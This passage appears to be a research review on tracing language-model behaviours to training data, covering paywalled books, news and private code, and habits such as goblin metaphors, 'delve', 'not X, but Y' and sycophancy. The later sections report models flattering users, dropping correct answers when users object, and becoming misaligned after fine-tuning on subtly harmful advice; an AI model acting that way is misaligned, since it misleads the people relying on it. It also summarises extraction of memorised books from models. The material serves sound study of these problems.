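No attribution method can reduce the second term, but Ilyas and Engstrom made it zero by fixing every random choice in training. They then computed how the final model's output depends on the weight of each training example. When they removed random 1% subsets from the fine-tuning data of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, their predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual results, while older methods did no better than guessing.

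This nearly solves the problem for small changes to a known training run. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), the calculation takes about as much computation as the training itself. It also requires the code, the order of the data and the random starting point, which a developer could easily leave out even if it published every document. And because the method extrapolates from tiny changes in weight, its success on random 1% subsets doesn't show that it would predict the effect of removing a whole category of text.

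Researchers with full data can also find problems they weren't looking for. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) used a model's internal activity to predict which behaviors about 260,000 preference pairs would strengthen or weaken. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in what the model then learned, and they led to clusters of pairs that taught it, for example, to invent web links and to flatter people with nonsensical theories of physics. But Goodfire's interventions only partly removed those two habits. Undoing the effects of data is harder than identifying the data, and it is harder still when a habit has many weak sources. Nautiyal cites work by Blank and colleagues in which many preference pairs each contributed a little to sycophancy.

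The practical value of open data is clearest when the same researchers study both open and closed models. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) built one tool to find odd behavior and another to trace it. They found plenty of odd behavior in closed models but could only describe it. When asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 said the sum was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. For Tülu 3, whose developers released all the training data, they could often trace odd behavior to a simple pattern in the fine-tuning examples, such as an accidental link between the wording of a prompt and the kind of answer that followed.

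Full training data lets a researcher delete, relabel or replace suspected examples and see whether the behavior changes. It doesn't guarantee that a small set of responsible examples exists, or that ranking examples by estimated influence will find it. Outsiders face both these difficulties and missing data, and they can't tell the two apart. If filtering a public corpus has no effect on a surrogate's behavior, the cause may be in text the corpus lacks, it may be spread over thousands of documents, or the ranking may be poor. The full training data would rule out only the first explanation, but researchers also need it to choose between the other two.

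## Whether public copies can replace licensed books, news and private code

Defenders and critics of proxy corpora disagree first about text that a developer licensed or took from behind a paywall. The web has many quotations, reviews and summaries of well-known books, and other sites rewrite or republish important news stories. Private code has fewer public traces, but public documentation and open-source projects cover many of the same tools. Defenders think a model could learn nearly the same things from this material as from the originals.

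Whether public copies can replace licensed text depends on what the model learned. A model can learn who the murderer is from a review of a detective novel, but not the sentence in which the detective reveals it. The facts, wording and style of a single answer can each come from a different source.

### Paywalled and free passages from the same books

The 2025 O'Reilly study tested OpenAI's models on 34 books from O'Reilly Media, a publisher of technical manuals whose founder was one of the researchers. Parts of each book are free and the rest is behind a paywall. The researchers showed a model a real passage among paraphrases of it and asked which was the original. They checked whether the model did better on books old enough to be in its training data than on books published too late to be included. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen older book gets a higher recognition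 score than a randomly chosen newer one, so 50% means no recognition.

GPT-4o scored 82% on paywalled passages and 64% on free ones. A model whose training data included the books only through public pages should score higher on the free passages. The earlier GPT-3.5 Turbo fits that pattern, with 64% on free passages and 54% on paywalled ones.

Newer manuals describe newer software, so a model might respond differently to them even if it had not trained on the older ones. To check this, the researchers also tested GPT-4o Mini, which has the same training cutoff as GPT-4o, and it scored close to 50%. This makes an obvious date cue unlikely, but a larger model could pick up on subtler ones, and it also memorizes more of its training text. Dates are a poor explanation for the gap between paywalled and free passages, since both come from the same books, unless the paywalled chapters contain more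 date-specific detail.

A bigger problem is that a score of 82% means a newer book outscores an older one in 18% of pairs, so the test can't establish that OpenAI used any particular title. The sample is also small, at 34 books. If half of them were older, a standard formula gives a 95% margin of error of about 14 points for the paywalled score and 19 for the free one. Those ranges overlap, but comparing the two scores on the same books is more precise than the overlap suggests.

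The result is decent evidence that GPT-4o learned from full manuals, but it doesn't show how OpenAI got them, because Library Genesis, a pirate library, had every book in the test.

### Which books have public substitutes

Jia and Nagaraj (2025), in *Cloze Encounters*, used a much larger sample of 12,916 books, about half of them in Books3. They gave each model the missing-name test from *Speak, Memory*, with up to 100 passages per book. The books in Books3 may be more popular than the others, which would make a direct comparison unfair, so the economists used the fact that Books3 has many books from the early 2010s and few from after 2018. If a book's publication year affects its score only through its chance of being in Books3, differences in scores between years reveal the effect of having the full text.

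By this estimate, inclusion in Books3 raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 2.3 for GPT-4o, from averages of about 12% and 11%. Claude, Gemini and the 70-billion-parameter Llama gained between 1.0 and 1.3 points, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama showed no detectable gain.

The effect was larger for books with few reader reviews. For books with more than 1,000 reviews it was negative, which Jia and Nagaraj find puzzling. They think popular books have many substitutes in the training data, such as summaries and reviews, while obscure books have few. If so, a proxy corpus without the books is reasonable for studying what a model knows about *The Catcher in the Rye*, but bad for studying what it knows about a little-read history of canal building.

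The assumption about publication years is questionable because the newest books may postdate a model's training data. The books outside Books3 are also an imperfect comparison group, because Jia and Nagaraj took the full text of their sample from Library Genesis. A developer that trained on that library could have used these books too, which would shrink the measured effect. This could partly explain why Claude, whose developer downloaded books from both collections, had a higher average score than the GPT models but a smaller gain.

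Sag, in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, objects to calling any of this "performance". He argues that filling in a name from a particular novel tests memory of that novel and is almost no evidence of whether the model translates or summarizes better. He is right about performance, but attribution researchers need a test like this, which is sensitive to exposure to one specific text.

### How much of a book models retain

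Other researchers have measured how much of a book's actual wording a model can reproduce. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3. Most models retained very little of most books, but the exceptions were dramatic:

| Book | Model | Share of the book the model could reproduce |
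|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | Llama 3.1 70B | 96% |
| *The Alchemist* | Llama 3.1 70B | 49% |
| *The Alchemist* | Qwen 2.5 72B | 6% |
| *The Alchemist* | DeepSeek V1 67B | 4% |
| *Sandman Slim* | Every model tested | Under 0.4% |

Closed models can retain whole books too. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports extracting near-verbatim copies of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers caution that results for particular books under particular conditions don't show that Claude generally memorizes more than its competitors.

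The most useful comparison for judging public substitutes is between Llama 3.1 and Microsoft's Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books. Llama 3.1 70B retained most of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, an essay collection by Ta-Nehisi Coates. Phi 4 could reproduce only four small parts of it, all famous quotations found across the web, such as verses from the King James Bible and part of a Barack Obama speech. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama is smaller than Phi 4 and still retained some of the book's own prose. Phi 4 evidently learned the quotations from public copies but none of the distinctive text around them.

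Large models from Meta, Alibaba and Google all reproduced the same two regions of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, and Cooper and colleagues confirmed that these regions contain quotations with many copies online. A researcher who found one of these passages in a model's output would have good reason to credit public text. If the output contained an ordinary paragraph from the middle of the novel, it would be wrong to credit a web page that quotes a famous line from the book.

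Testing whether a model can reproduce a book is a much better way to show that it was trained on the book than that it wasn't. Meta trained its Llama models on Books3, which includes *Sandman Slim*, but the models could reproduce almost none of that novel. They may still have learned its plot, or something about how to write urban fantasy.

### News

News is easier to replace, at least for general knowledge. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. The first used the full collection. The second excluded sites that now block AI crawlers, which removed 8% of the tokens. The third also excluded 1,158 news publishers, which removed roughly another 4%. Their average scores on ten standard tests were 42.5%, 42.8% and 42.6%, respectively.

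One reason is that copies of the articles remained in the collection. In the full collection, 0.354% of documents shared a run of 50 words or word pieces with a page from The New York Times. After the team removed the blocked sites, including the Times itself, 0.267% still did, and many of the remaining matches were republished articles.

Fan and colleagues also wrote 1,000 factual questions about details in Times articles. The model trained on the full collection answered 28.9% correctly, compared with 27.5% without the blocked sites and 27.3% when news publishers were also removed. The researchers interpret the drop as a loss of specific knowledge. But it amounts to about 15 questions, which could easily be chance, and models this small knew few such details to begin with. The researchers acknowledge that the results may differ for larger models.

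Specialist publishing was harder to replace. The team took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without the blocked sites and trained it on another 100 billion tokens, either with or without text from the major medical sites. Including those sites raised the score on a test of biomedical research from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on a set of health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. Adding major news sites in the same way did not improve answers about Reuters articles.

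These experiments removed only text that a crawler had already collected, so they can't show what a developer gains from a licensed archive that was never on the open web. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) used such material, including paywalled newspapers, available through the National Library of Norway. The team trained one 7-billion-parameter model on about 40 billion words without publishers' books and newspapers, then further trained copies of it on different kinds of published text. Newspapers raised the average score on Norwegian tasks by 6.37% and nonfiction books by 3.22%, while fiction lowered it by 1.40%. The comparison was with the original model, so some of the gains could come from the extra training itself.

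The advantage nearly disappeared when De la Rosa and colleagues started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mostly on English text. More data may add little to a model already trained on so much. Mistral 7B may also have been trained on similar books and newspapers, but its developer had not disclosed the training data. The team considers both explanations and regrets not using a fully documented model such as OLMo. As in outside attribution, they could not control what the model had already been trained on, only what they added.

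The evidence is less favorable to public substitutes when the question is about one particular event. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) compared how well models predicted a text when they had trained on it and when they hadn't, which is close to measuring the effect of removing it from the training data. Apart from artificial text, the examples with fairly large differences were most often news reports of specific events. Duplication also affects how much exact wording models memorize. *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs* (Freeman, Rippe and colleagues, 2024) found that models had memorized little of arbitrary New York Times articles but much more of widely duplicated ones.

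Public text is a good substitute for widely covered news, but probably not for a local court report from 1987 that exists only in a publisher's archive.

### Private code

There is little evidence on private code. No published experiment seems to have trained a model with and without private repositories, or compared a model's recognition of private and public code as the O'Reilly study did for books. Outsiders would need the private code to run either test, and the companies that have it rarely want to publish it.

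Recent public code datasets don't replace private code. The dataset in *Code2LoRA* (2026) contains only source and test files from public projects with permissive licences. It excludes private repositories, and also the commit messages and discussions that explain why programmers changed something. The team chose not to heavily scrub personal information because that would alter the names of functions and classes, which the models in their tests have to predict.

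A model can learn how to open a database connection in Python from public documentation and thousands of open projects. It can learn from public text that a certain bank's programmers must first call an internal function named, say, `ledger_open_v3` only if someone has leaked the code or posted an error message containing the name. A model that completes this name correctly without seeing it in the prompt has probably trained on the code or on something derived from it. But a model may also learn skills from private code that don't involve distinctive names, such as how to make a small change safely in a huge old program. Nobody outside the model's developers knows how much of that skill it could have learned from GitHub.

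### A technique from a paywalled manual

Suppose a model explains how to rename a column in a busy database without taking the website offline. It recommends adding a new column, writing to both columns for a while, copying the old rows across in batches, switching the program to read from the new column, and only then deleting the old one. A paywalled manual teaches this method in chapter 9. A researcher searches a proxy corpus and finds:

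- the database's official documentation on adding and deleting columns
- a blog post that describes the same five steps
- a forum question from someone whose copying step is too slow
- a review of the manual that summarizes chapter 9
- the publisher's sales page, with a table of contents and a free extract.

The blog post ranks first because it resembles the whole answer. It may well deserve credit for the steps, provided that the developer trained on it. But a model that had read only the manual would give the same steps, so the match can't distinguish between the two. The researcher needs details that are likely if the model saw the manual and unlikely if it saw only the public pages. In terms of probability,

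odds after = odds before × P(detail | full manual) / P(detail | public pages only),

where the odds compare training that included the full manual with training that included only the public pages. The percentages in this table are invented, but they illustrate how the evidence works:

| Detail in the model's answer | Probability with the full manual | Probability with public pages only | Odds multiply by, if present | Odds multiply by, if absent |
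|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five correct steps | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| The order of the chapters, if no table of contents is online | 10% | 1% | 10 | 0.91 |
| An uncorrected misprint | 5% | 0.05% | 100 | 0.95 |
| A long passage that nobody has quoted online | 2% | 0.002% | 1,000 | 0.98 |

In this example, the sales page has a table of contents, so the order of the chapters provides almost no evidence. The order of the examples within chapter 9 would be better evidence if the free extract doesn't include them.

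A misprint is stronger evidence. PostgreSQL, a common database, normally accepts connections on port 5432. If the manual misprints this as 5423 and the model repeats the mistake in the same example, the official documentation is an unlikely source. The researcher should first check that no public page contains the error, including any correction the publisher has posted. Starting from even odds that the model trained on the full manual, finding the misprint in its output would raise the probability to 99%. Not finding it would lower the probability only to 49%, because most models don't retain most of their training text.

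The unquoted passage is the strongest evidence, but it is hard to show that nobody has quoted it, since even Nasr and colleagues' 9 TB collection missed many passages that were on the web. The multipliers also can't simply be combined when the details overlap, so a passage that contains the misprint counts as a single piece of evidence.

A perfect match in wording would be evidence that the model learned from the manual rather than the public pages, but it would not show that the developer had a licence, because the text could have come from a pirated copy. Details specific to an edition can sometimes narrow down the source. Cooper and colleagues note that the Books3 copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* has British spellings such as "Mum" and ends with the first chapter of the next book. A model that reproduced both features would probably have learned from that file or a copy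 of it. However, a licensed edition and a pirated scan of it may have no such differences.

The researcher can then treat facts, wording and style as three separate behaviors, each with its own removal effect. Either the manual or the blog post is enough to teach the five steps, so removing only one would probably leave the facts unchanged. If the model repeats a paragraph found only in the manual, removing the manual would remove that paragraph, so the manual has a large effect on the wording. The numbered list and the friendly closing offer of help may have come from post-training instead. A tool that gives the blog post a single score for the whole answer would combine plausible credit for the facts with false credit for the wording and style.

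## Whether preference data and rewards create habits that web text only resembles

An outsider could search a paywalled manual if the publisher provided it, but much of post-training leaves nothing comparable to search, because the model learns from scores and preference labels. A habit such as ending every reply with an offer of help can come from a pattern in those scores or labels, even if no training document recommends it. A search of the web would still find examples of that habit, as it would for nearly every verbal habit.

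Researchers have closely studied three such habits: ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins, the overuse of words like "delve", and abandoning a correct answer when the user objects.

### OpenAI's goblins

In late 2025 ChatGPT began putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into its metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company found the cause. Users had complained that GPT-5.1, released that November, was overfamiliar, and staff were checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins asked them to check for that word too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

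The habit grew again with GPT-5.4, this time with a clear pattern. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" option told the model to be a playful mentor who undercuts pretension with humor. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. By these figures, the average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as the average response without that setting.

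OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers that mentioned the creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. Because the compared answers were to the same task, a difference in topic can't explain the result. OpenAI does not report how many datasets it audited or how much the scores differed.

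The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without those instructions. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop, in which a developer reuses a model's answers as fine-tuning examples and the next model learns the habit from them. It found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, and identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related tics. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

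OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training, so the company added a stopgap instruction to Codex never to mention such creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. Willison (2026) quoted the instruction the day before OpenAI published its explanation.

A search of public text would have found a strong candidate for the source of ChatGPT's goblins, but it was published five months after people had noticed them in April 2025. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 Thinking in ChatGPT (aka Research Goblin) is shockingly good at search*, told readers of his well-known blog that he had started calling the model his "Research Goblin". The post appeared two months before GPT-5.1 came out, and readers of an online forum suggested it as the origin. One of them pointed out that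 OpenAI's account doesn't explain why the Nerdy personality drifted toward goblins in the first place, but stopped believing the post was the origin after learning about the earlier goblins.

OpenAI argues against an internet origin by saying that a broad online trend would have spread more evenly across ChatGPT. But instructions to be nerdy would make the model draw on the way nerdy people write online, so mentions of goblins learned from the web would also cluster in that setting. Bogdanovici, in *how an rl glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, calls the argument reasonable but insufficient, and proposes that the model got the vocabulary from internet culture and the reward made it use those words more. The better evidence is that the reward favored creature words and that mentions rose as training went on, with and without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI doesn't report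 retraining a model without the reward, so we don't know how much removing it would change the number of mentions.

Even a search of GPT-5.5's complete fine-tuning data would give only part of the answer. It would find the goblin examples, which probably helped teach GPT-5.5 the habit. But an earlier model wrote at least some of those examples after a reward had changed that model's style, and the reward isn't in the text.

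### Words like "delve"

After ChatGPT's release, words such as "delve", "intricate" and "underscore" suddenly became more common in scientific abstracts. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) identified 21 of these words that GPT-3.5 also overused and tried to find out why.

Juzek and Ward first checked public text and found the words far rarer in Wikipedia, in a collection of mostly news text, and in PubMed and arXiv abstracts than in abstracts by GPT-3.5. They also tested a popular theory that "delve" came from the English of the people who rate models' answers, such as Nigerian English. They found no support for this in a corpus of national varieties of English, but most of its samples have only about a million words, so a word that occurs a few times per million would barely appear in them.

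These word counts are much more informative than a resemblance search would have been, because they show that the model uses the words more often than its likely sources do. Given a sentence that "delves into the intricacies" of something, a resemblance search would return some of the many essays and abstracts that use the same phrase. If the corpus dates from after 2022, ChatGPT may have written some of them.

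Juzek and Ward then tested whether human evaluators like these words. They had GPT-3.5 write pairs of abstracts, one with several of the words and one with none, and asked 201 people in India which they preferred. The 607 usable ratings slightly favored the abstracts without the words, though the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.174). Raters clearly disliked abstracts that used "delve" in the first sentence. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants had come to associate the word with ChatGPT. They also think forcing the model to include particular words made some abstracts worse.

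Juzek and Ward tried again in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025). They gave two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 the first halves of 9,853 PubMed abstracts to continue. One version had only been pretrained, and the other had also been through instruction training, including preference tuning.

| Word | Uses per million words, pretrained version | Uses per million words, instruction-trained version |
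|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

The exact ratios mean little, because 0.6 uses per million is only one or two uses in the whole sample. "Radar" is probably an accident, because several of the original abstracts were about radar and only the instruction-trained model kept to the subject. But the general pattern is convincing, since 28 of 32 words that other researchers had already flagged became more common after instruction training.

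This comparison can't show that preference tuning was responsible, because the second model had also undergone supervised fine-tuning. Juzek and Ward therefore ran a second experiment, with human evaluators. They had Llama write 500 versions of each abstract and chose 30 pairs of similar length, in which one version used many of the favored words and the other few. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, where AI companies often hire raters. Participants chose the version with more of the favored words 52.4% of the time.

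The evidence for this preference is weaker than it would be if the main test's p < 0.01 could be taken at face value. That test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, even though each participant rated up to 20 pairs. Juzek and Ward also fitted a regression that allows for differences between participants and between pairs. Its estimate is also 52.4%, with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 49% to 56% and includes an even split. The regression's very small p-value comes from comparing the result with zero instead of 50%.

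The experiment also provides no evidence about "delve", because Juzek and Ward had removed every version containing any of the original 21 words to avoid the backlash against well-known AI words. "Nuanced", which had the largest increase in Llama, seems to have put participants off too. When the version with more favored words contained it, they chose that version only 46.6% of the time. Evaluators who worked before ChatGPT became famous may well have liked "delve", but neither experiment shows that they did.

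If evaluators do have a slight preference, training can magnify it. In the standard model of preference data, one answer beats another with probability 1/(1 + e^(−r)), where r is the difference in their rewards. A 52.4% preference therefore corresponds to r = ln(52.4/47.6), or about 0.096. With ideal training, the model's odds of writing the first answer instead of the second change as follows:

odds after = odds before × e^(r/β).

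Here β is a setting that limits how far the model can move from its starting point. The odds rise 2.6-fold with β = 0.1 and 6.8-fold with β = 0.05. A preference too small for any evaluator to notice could therefore visibly change a model's prose, although it would not by itself produce the eighty-fold increase in "nuanced".

Later papers disagree about what the 2024 study found. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) says the study concluded that preference tuning was the most likely cause, which overstates its mixed result. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, more accurately describe the mechanism as unsettled.

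Evidence from other languages also suggests a shared cause. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compared model-written and human news text. According to the Korean study, a verb meaning roughly "emphasize" was overused in 24 of the 34 languages. It seems unlikely that public text in so many languages independently produced the same habit. Mostly English preference data could produce it if the model carries the preferred concept into other languages, but so could mostly English pretraining data.

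### "Not X, but Y"

The same dispute extends from words to a sentence construction. Chatbots are notorious for denying something nobody has claimed and then asserting the alternative. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) names web text such as copywriting, motivational posts and landing pages as one source of the habit, but acknowledges that nobody has measured this influence. A search of a web corpus would quickly support the idea, because such pages are full of the construction.

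*Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for a source in post-training. Five commercial models used the Mandarin version of the construction 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as people did. In five families of open models, it became more common after supervised fine-tuning. It became more common again after preference tuning in Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, the two families with a published checkpoint from that stage. In their preference data, the share of answers containing the construction was 14.7% higher among preferred than rejected answers for Tülu 3, and 26.5% higher for OLMo 2.

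Reward models often favored the construction too. Peng and colleagues took answers that used it without good reason in context and reversed the order, changing "not X, but Y" to "Y, not X". Three of the five reward models scored the original higher in 68% to 77% of the cases where the scores differed. A fourth favored the original less strongly, and the fifth favored the reversed order.

This is better evidence than the resemblance to motivational posts, because it comes from data and scoring models that developers use in training. It is still observational, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. Ten of the twelve open checkpoints also used the construction much less than people did, even though most had gone through some post-training. The training data that made the construction so common in the commercial models is not public.

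### Agreeing under pressure

Preference data can teach sycophancy directly. Sharma and colleagues, as summarized by Wu and colleagues, found that answers matching a user's stated view often got higher ratings. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering, and said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (Willison, 2025). In such cases, someone with access to the ratings could find examples of evaluators rewarding agreement.

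*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter version of Ai2's Olmo 3 switched from a correct answer to a wrong one when the user objected. The model answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could get right, and after each correct answer the user objected in one of eleven ways, from "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model acknowledge its mistake.

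It did so 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after preference tuning. The final stage of reinforcement learning left the rate about the same. Most of the increase came from one half of the preference data, in which the capable Qwen3-32B had written every preferred answer and the tiny Qwen3-0.6B every rejected one. The team trained new models on only these pairs, some with Ai2's original labels and others with the labels swapped.

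| Training of Olmo 3 7B | Share of correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 12% |
| Then the full preference set | 32% |
| Then only the pairs written by the two Qwen3 models | 35% |
| Then the same pairs with the labels swapped | 0.6% |

The swap is the cleanest experiment on any of these habits. Both models had the same pretraining, started from the same checkpoint, and trained on the same prompts and answers. Only the labels differed, so they must account for the gap between 35% and 0.6%.

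Yet the pairs look harmless. Only 4% of the full preference set consists of conversations with more than one turn. Blank and colleagues found just 11 pairs in which a user corrects a fact, and in those the user was typically asking for a reasonable update, which both answers provided. A model they used as a judge classified about 6% of both preferred and rejected answers as endorsing the user's views. When exactly one answer in a pair accepted a false claim by the user, it was the preferred one only 10.6% of the time, so on the surface the data taught the model to resist false claims.

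### How a neutral pair can teach a habit

The explanation lies in what the labels have in common. If Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred answer and Qwen3-0.6B every rejected one, the labels amount to a record of which model wrote what. Blank and colleagues note that the reward that best fits them is

r(y) = ln(p_C(y) / p_R(y)),

where p_C(y) is the probability that the preferred teacher would write answer y, and p_R(y) is the same probability for the rejected teacher. Training on this reward pushes the student to become more like the first teacher and less like the second.

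The formula applies to any answer, including those that never appear in the training data. Suppose y is giving in to a mistaken user. The reward is then roughly ln(s_C/s_R), where s_C and s_R are the rates at which the two teachers give in. Qwen3-32B gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, so the reward for giving in is ln(22.5), or about +3.1. Swapping the labels makes it −3.1. If the two teachers gave in equally often, the reward would be zero.

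For this to matter, the student has to apply what it learns from ordinary questions when users argue with it. The formula doesn't guarantee that, but it is plausible because the student uses the same parameters in both situations. Parameter changes that make thousands of unrelated answers more like Qwen3-32B's may also give the student Qwen3-32B's general dispositions. Something similar happens when a model picks up another model's trait from sequences of numbers.

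A toy calculation shows why no single pair needs to look suspicious. If each pair raises the student's tendency to give in by a steady 0.01, plus a random amount of about 1 in either direction, the random part of any one pair is about a hundred times larger than the steady part. But over n pairs the steady part adds up to 0.01n, while the random parts mostly cancel and leave about √n. After 125,000 pairs, the steady part is 1,250 and the random part is about 350.

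Blank and colleagues tested the explanation by training 15 students with different pairs of teachers from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families. The log ratio of the two teachers' rates of giving in accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Larger models tend to give in more, so this ratio also partly reflects differences in size and ability. The students may be learning to resemble larger models in general, with sycophancy as one side effect. Either way, they learn it from the contrast between the two teachers. Six other training methods that use such contrasts raised the rate at least as much, while fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone raised it less than half as much.

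Filtering did not reduce the sycophancy, as one would expect if its cause is spread across many pairs. The team used Xiao and Aranguri's ranking method, which had worked well on OLMo 2, and deleted as many as 60,000 pairs, twice as many as in that study. Training on about 75,000 randomly chosen pairs from the set of 260,000 was enough to reproduce the sycophancy in full, so even a large deletion can leave enough pairs to cause it.

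These results come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one kind of conversation. They also depend on how the developer made the preference pairs. In the original Tülu 3, whose preferred answers came from a varied pool of models, preference tuning slightly reduced the habit. When the team replaced those answers with new ones from the two Qwen3 models, the rate of the habit more than doubled.

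A search of public text would have led to a very different explanation. When the model gives in to a user, it typically apologizes and changes its answer, so the closest web pages would probably be customer-service scripts, polite forum replies and published ChatGPT conversations. A reader could conclude that the model had learned to give in from people who apologize online. Searching the preference data would be no more helpful, because the best matches would probably be the 11 pairs in which a user corrects a fact, and those are harmless and far too few to matter.

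### What pretraining contributed

Defenders of proxy corpora argue that post-training in general only amplifies what pretraining supplied, and they can say the same of rewards and preferences. For example, a reward for playful metaphors can favor goblins only if the model sometimes writes about them, and it learned about them from stories and games.

*The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) proposes that models learn to use em dashes as dividers from web text in markdown, a simple formatting language, and that post-training then strengthens or suppresses the tendency. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words, while the Llama models Freeburg tested used none. The pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B used 0.49 per 1,000 words, so the tendency existed before post-training.

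That is weak evidence for crediting markdown. Eight published essays by people averaged 3.2 em dashes per 1,000 words, so a lower rate in a pretrained model shows only that it was trained on ordinary prose. Freeburg could also compare the pretrained and finished versions only for Llama, whose finished version doesn't have the habit. The OpenAI and Anthropic models that do have it have no public pretrained versions.

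*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) offers a better test of how much of a habit exists before post-training. Parikh asked models about everyday choices, such as what to name a cat, and varied how the user phrased the question. Before post-training, OLMo 3.1 32B agreed 9 percentage points more often when the user added "right?" than when the user asked neutrally. After preference tuning, the difference was 16 points. This fits the idea that post-training amplifies an existing habit, although the pretrained version of the smaller Olmo 3 7B showed no such difference.

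Parikh also found that, after post-training, all four families of open models he tested agreed more readily with a tentative "maybe?" than with a confident "right?", by 10 to 28 points. The pretrained versions showed no detectable difference, though they had surely learned both words and how people respond to them.

A model that had never encountered goblins could not mention them too often, though the same reward might have led it to mention raccoons more instead. But people usually ask why one model has a habit that others lack, and models trained on much the same web text can differ widely. The two versions of Olmo 3 trained on opposite labels had identical pretraining, yet one gave in to mistaken users almost sixty times as often as the other.

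The reply also doesn't justify crediting a particular page. Goblins appear in so many books, games and forum posts that removing any one source from pretraining would change almost nothing. This applies to the "Research Goblin" post too, even if OpenAI trained on it.

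## Whether resemblance can find the cause when another model wrote the data

When a developer trains a student model on a teacher model's answers, anyone who had those answers could search them, whereas a reward leaves no text to search. An outsider usually has only the web, which is full of human writing on the same subjects. Several experiments from 2026 suggest that this writing is often a poor substitute for the teacher's answers, because some of what a student learns from them has little to do with their subject.

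### Villains on the web

Vetter and colleagues ran the most direct test. They fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written. This produced emergent misalignment: between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned.

The team used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into thousands of recognizable features, to see what had changed inside the models. The bad advice had strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation and jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a chatbot out of its rules. Some of these features can cause the misbehavior on their own. When the team artificially strengthened one of them in a well-behaved Gemma 3 27B, 62% of its answers became misaligned, a higher share than the bad advice had produced in any model.

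The team then looked for the features' origin in a proxy corpus of one million Common Crawl pages, drawn equally from 24 topics. They ranked the pages by how strongly each activated a harmful feature. The top pages included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic political commentary. These results suggest the appealing explanation that the model learned to act like a villain by reading about villains.

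Vetter and colleagues then trained models on what they had found, a step many attribution studies would have skipped. For each of three features, they selected 1,000 high-ranking pages. A Llama model wrote a user's prompt for each page, and GPT-4o mini tidied the page without changing its content or tone. In a second version, GPT-4o mini used the page only as inspiration for a new prompt and answer. The team also repeated the experiment with random pages.

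| Training data for Gemma 3 27B | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written pages, tidied | 4.58% | 32.08% |
| Model-written pairs based on the same kind of pages | 10.42% | 9.58% |
| Model-written pairs based on random pages | 3.96% | Comparable to the row above |

The 4.58% is the best result for human text across three models and several training settings. With gentler training, the models stayed more coherent but hardly misbehaved.

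The topic may have mattered. GPT-4o mini wrote the pairs in both of the last two rows, and those based on villain pages produced over two and a half times as much misalignment as the others. Across models and settings, the villain pairs raised the odds of a misaligned answer by a factor of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.5). Pairs built from one model's pages also produced misalignment in another model. Gemma 2 9B gave misaligned answers 10.83% of the time after training on pairs derived from a Gemma 3 feature.

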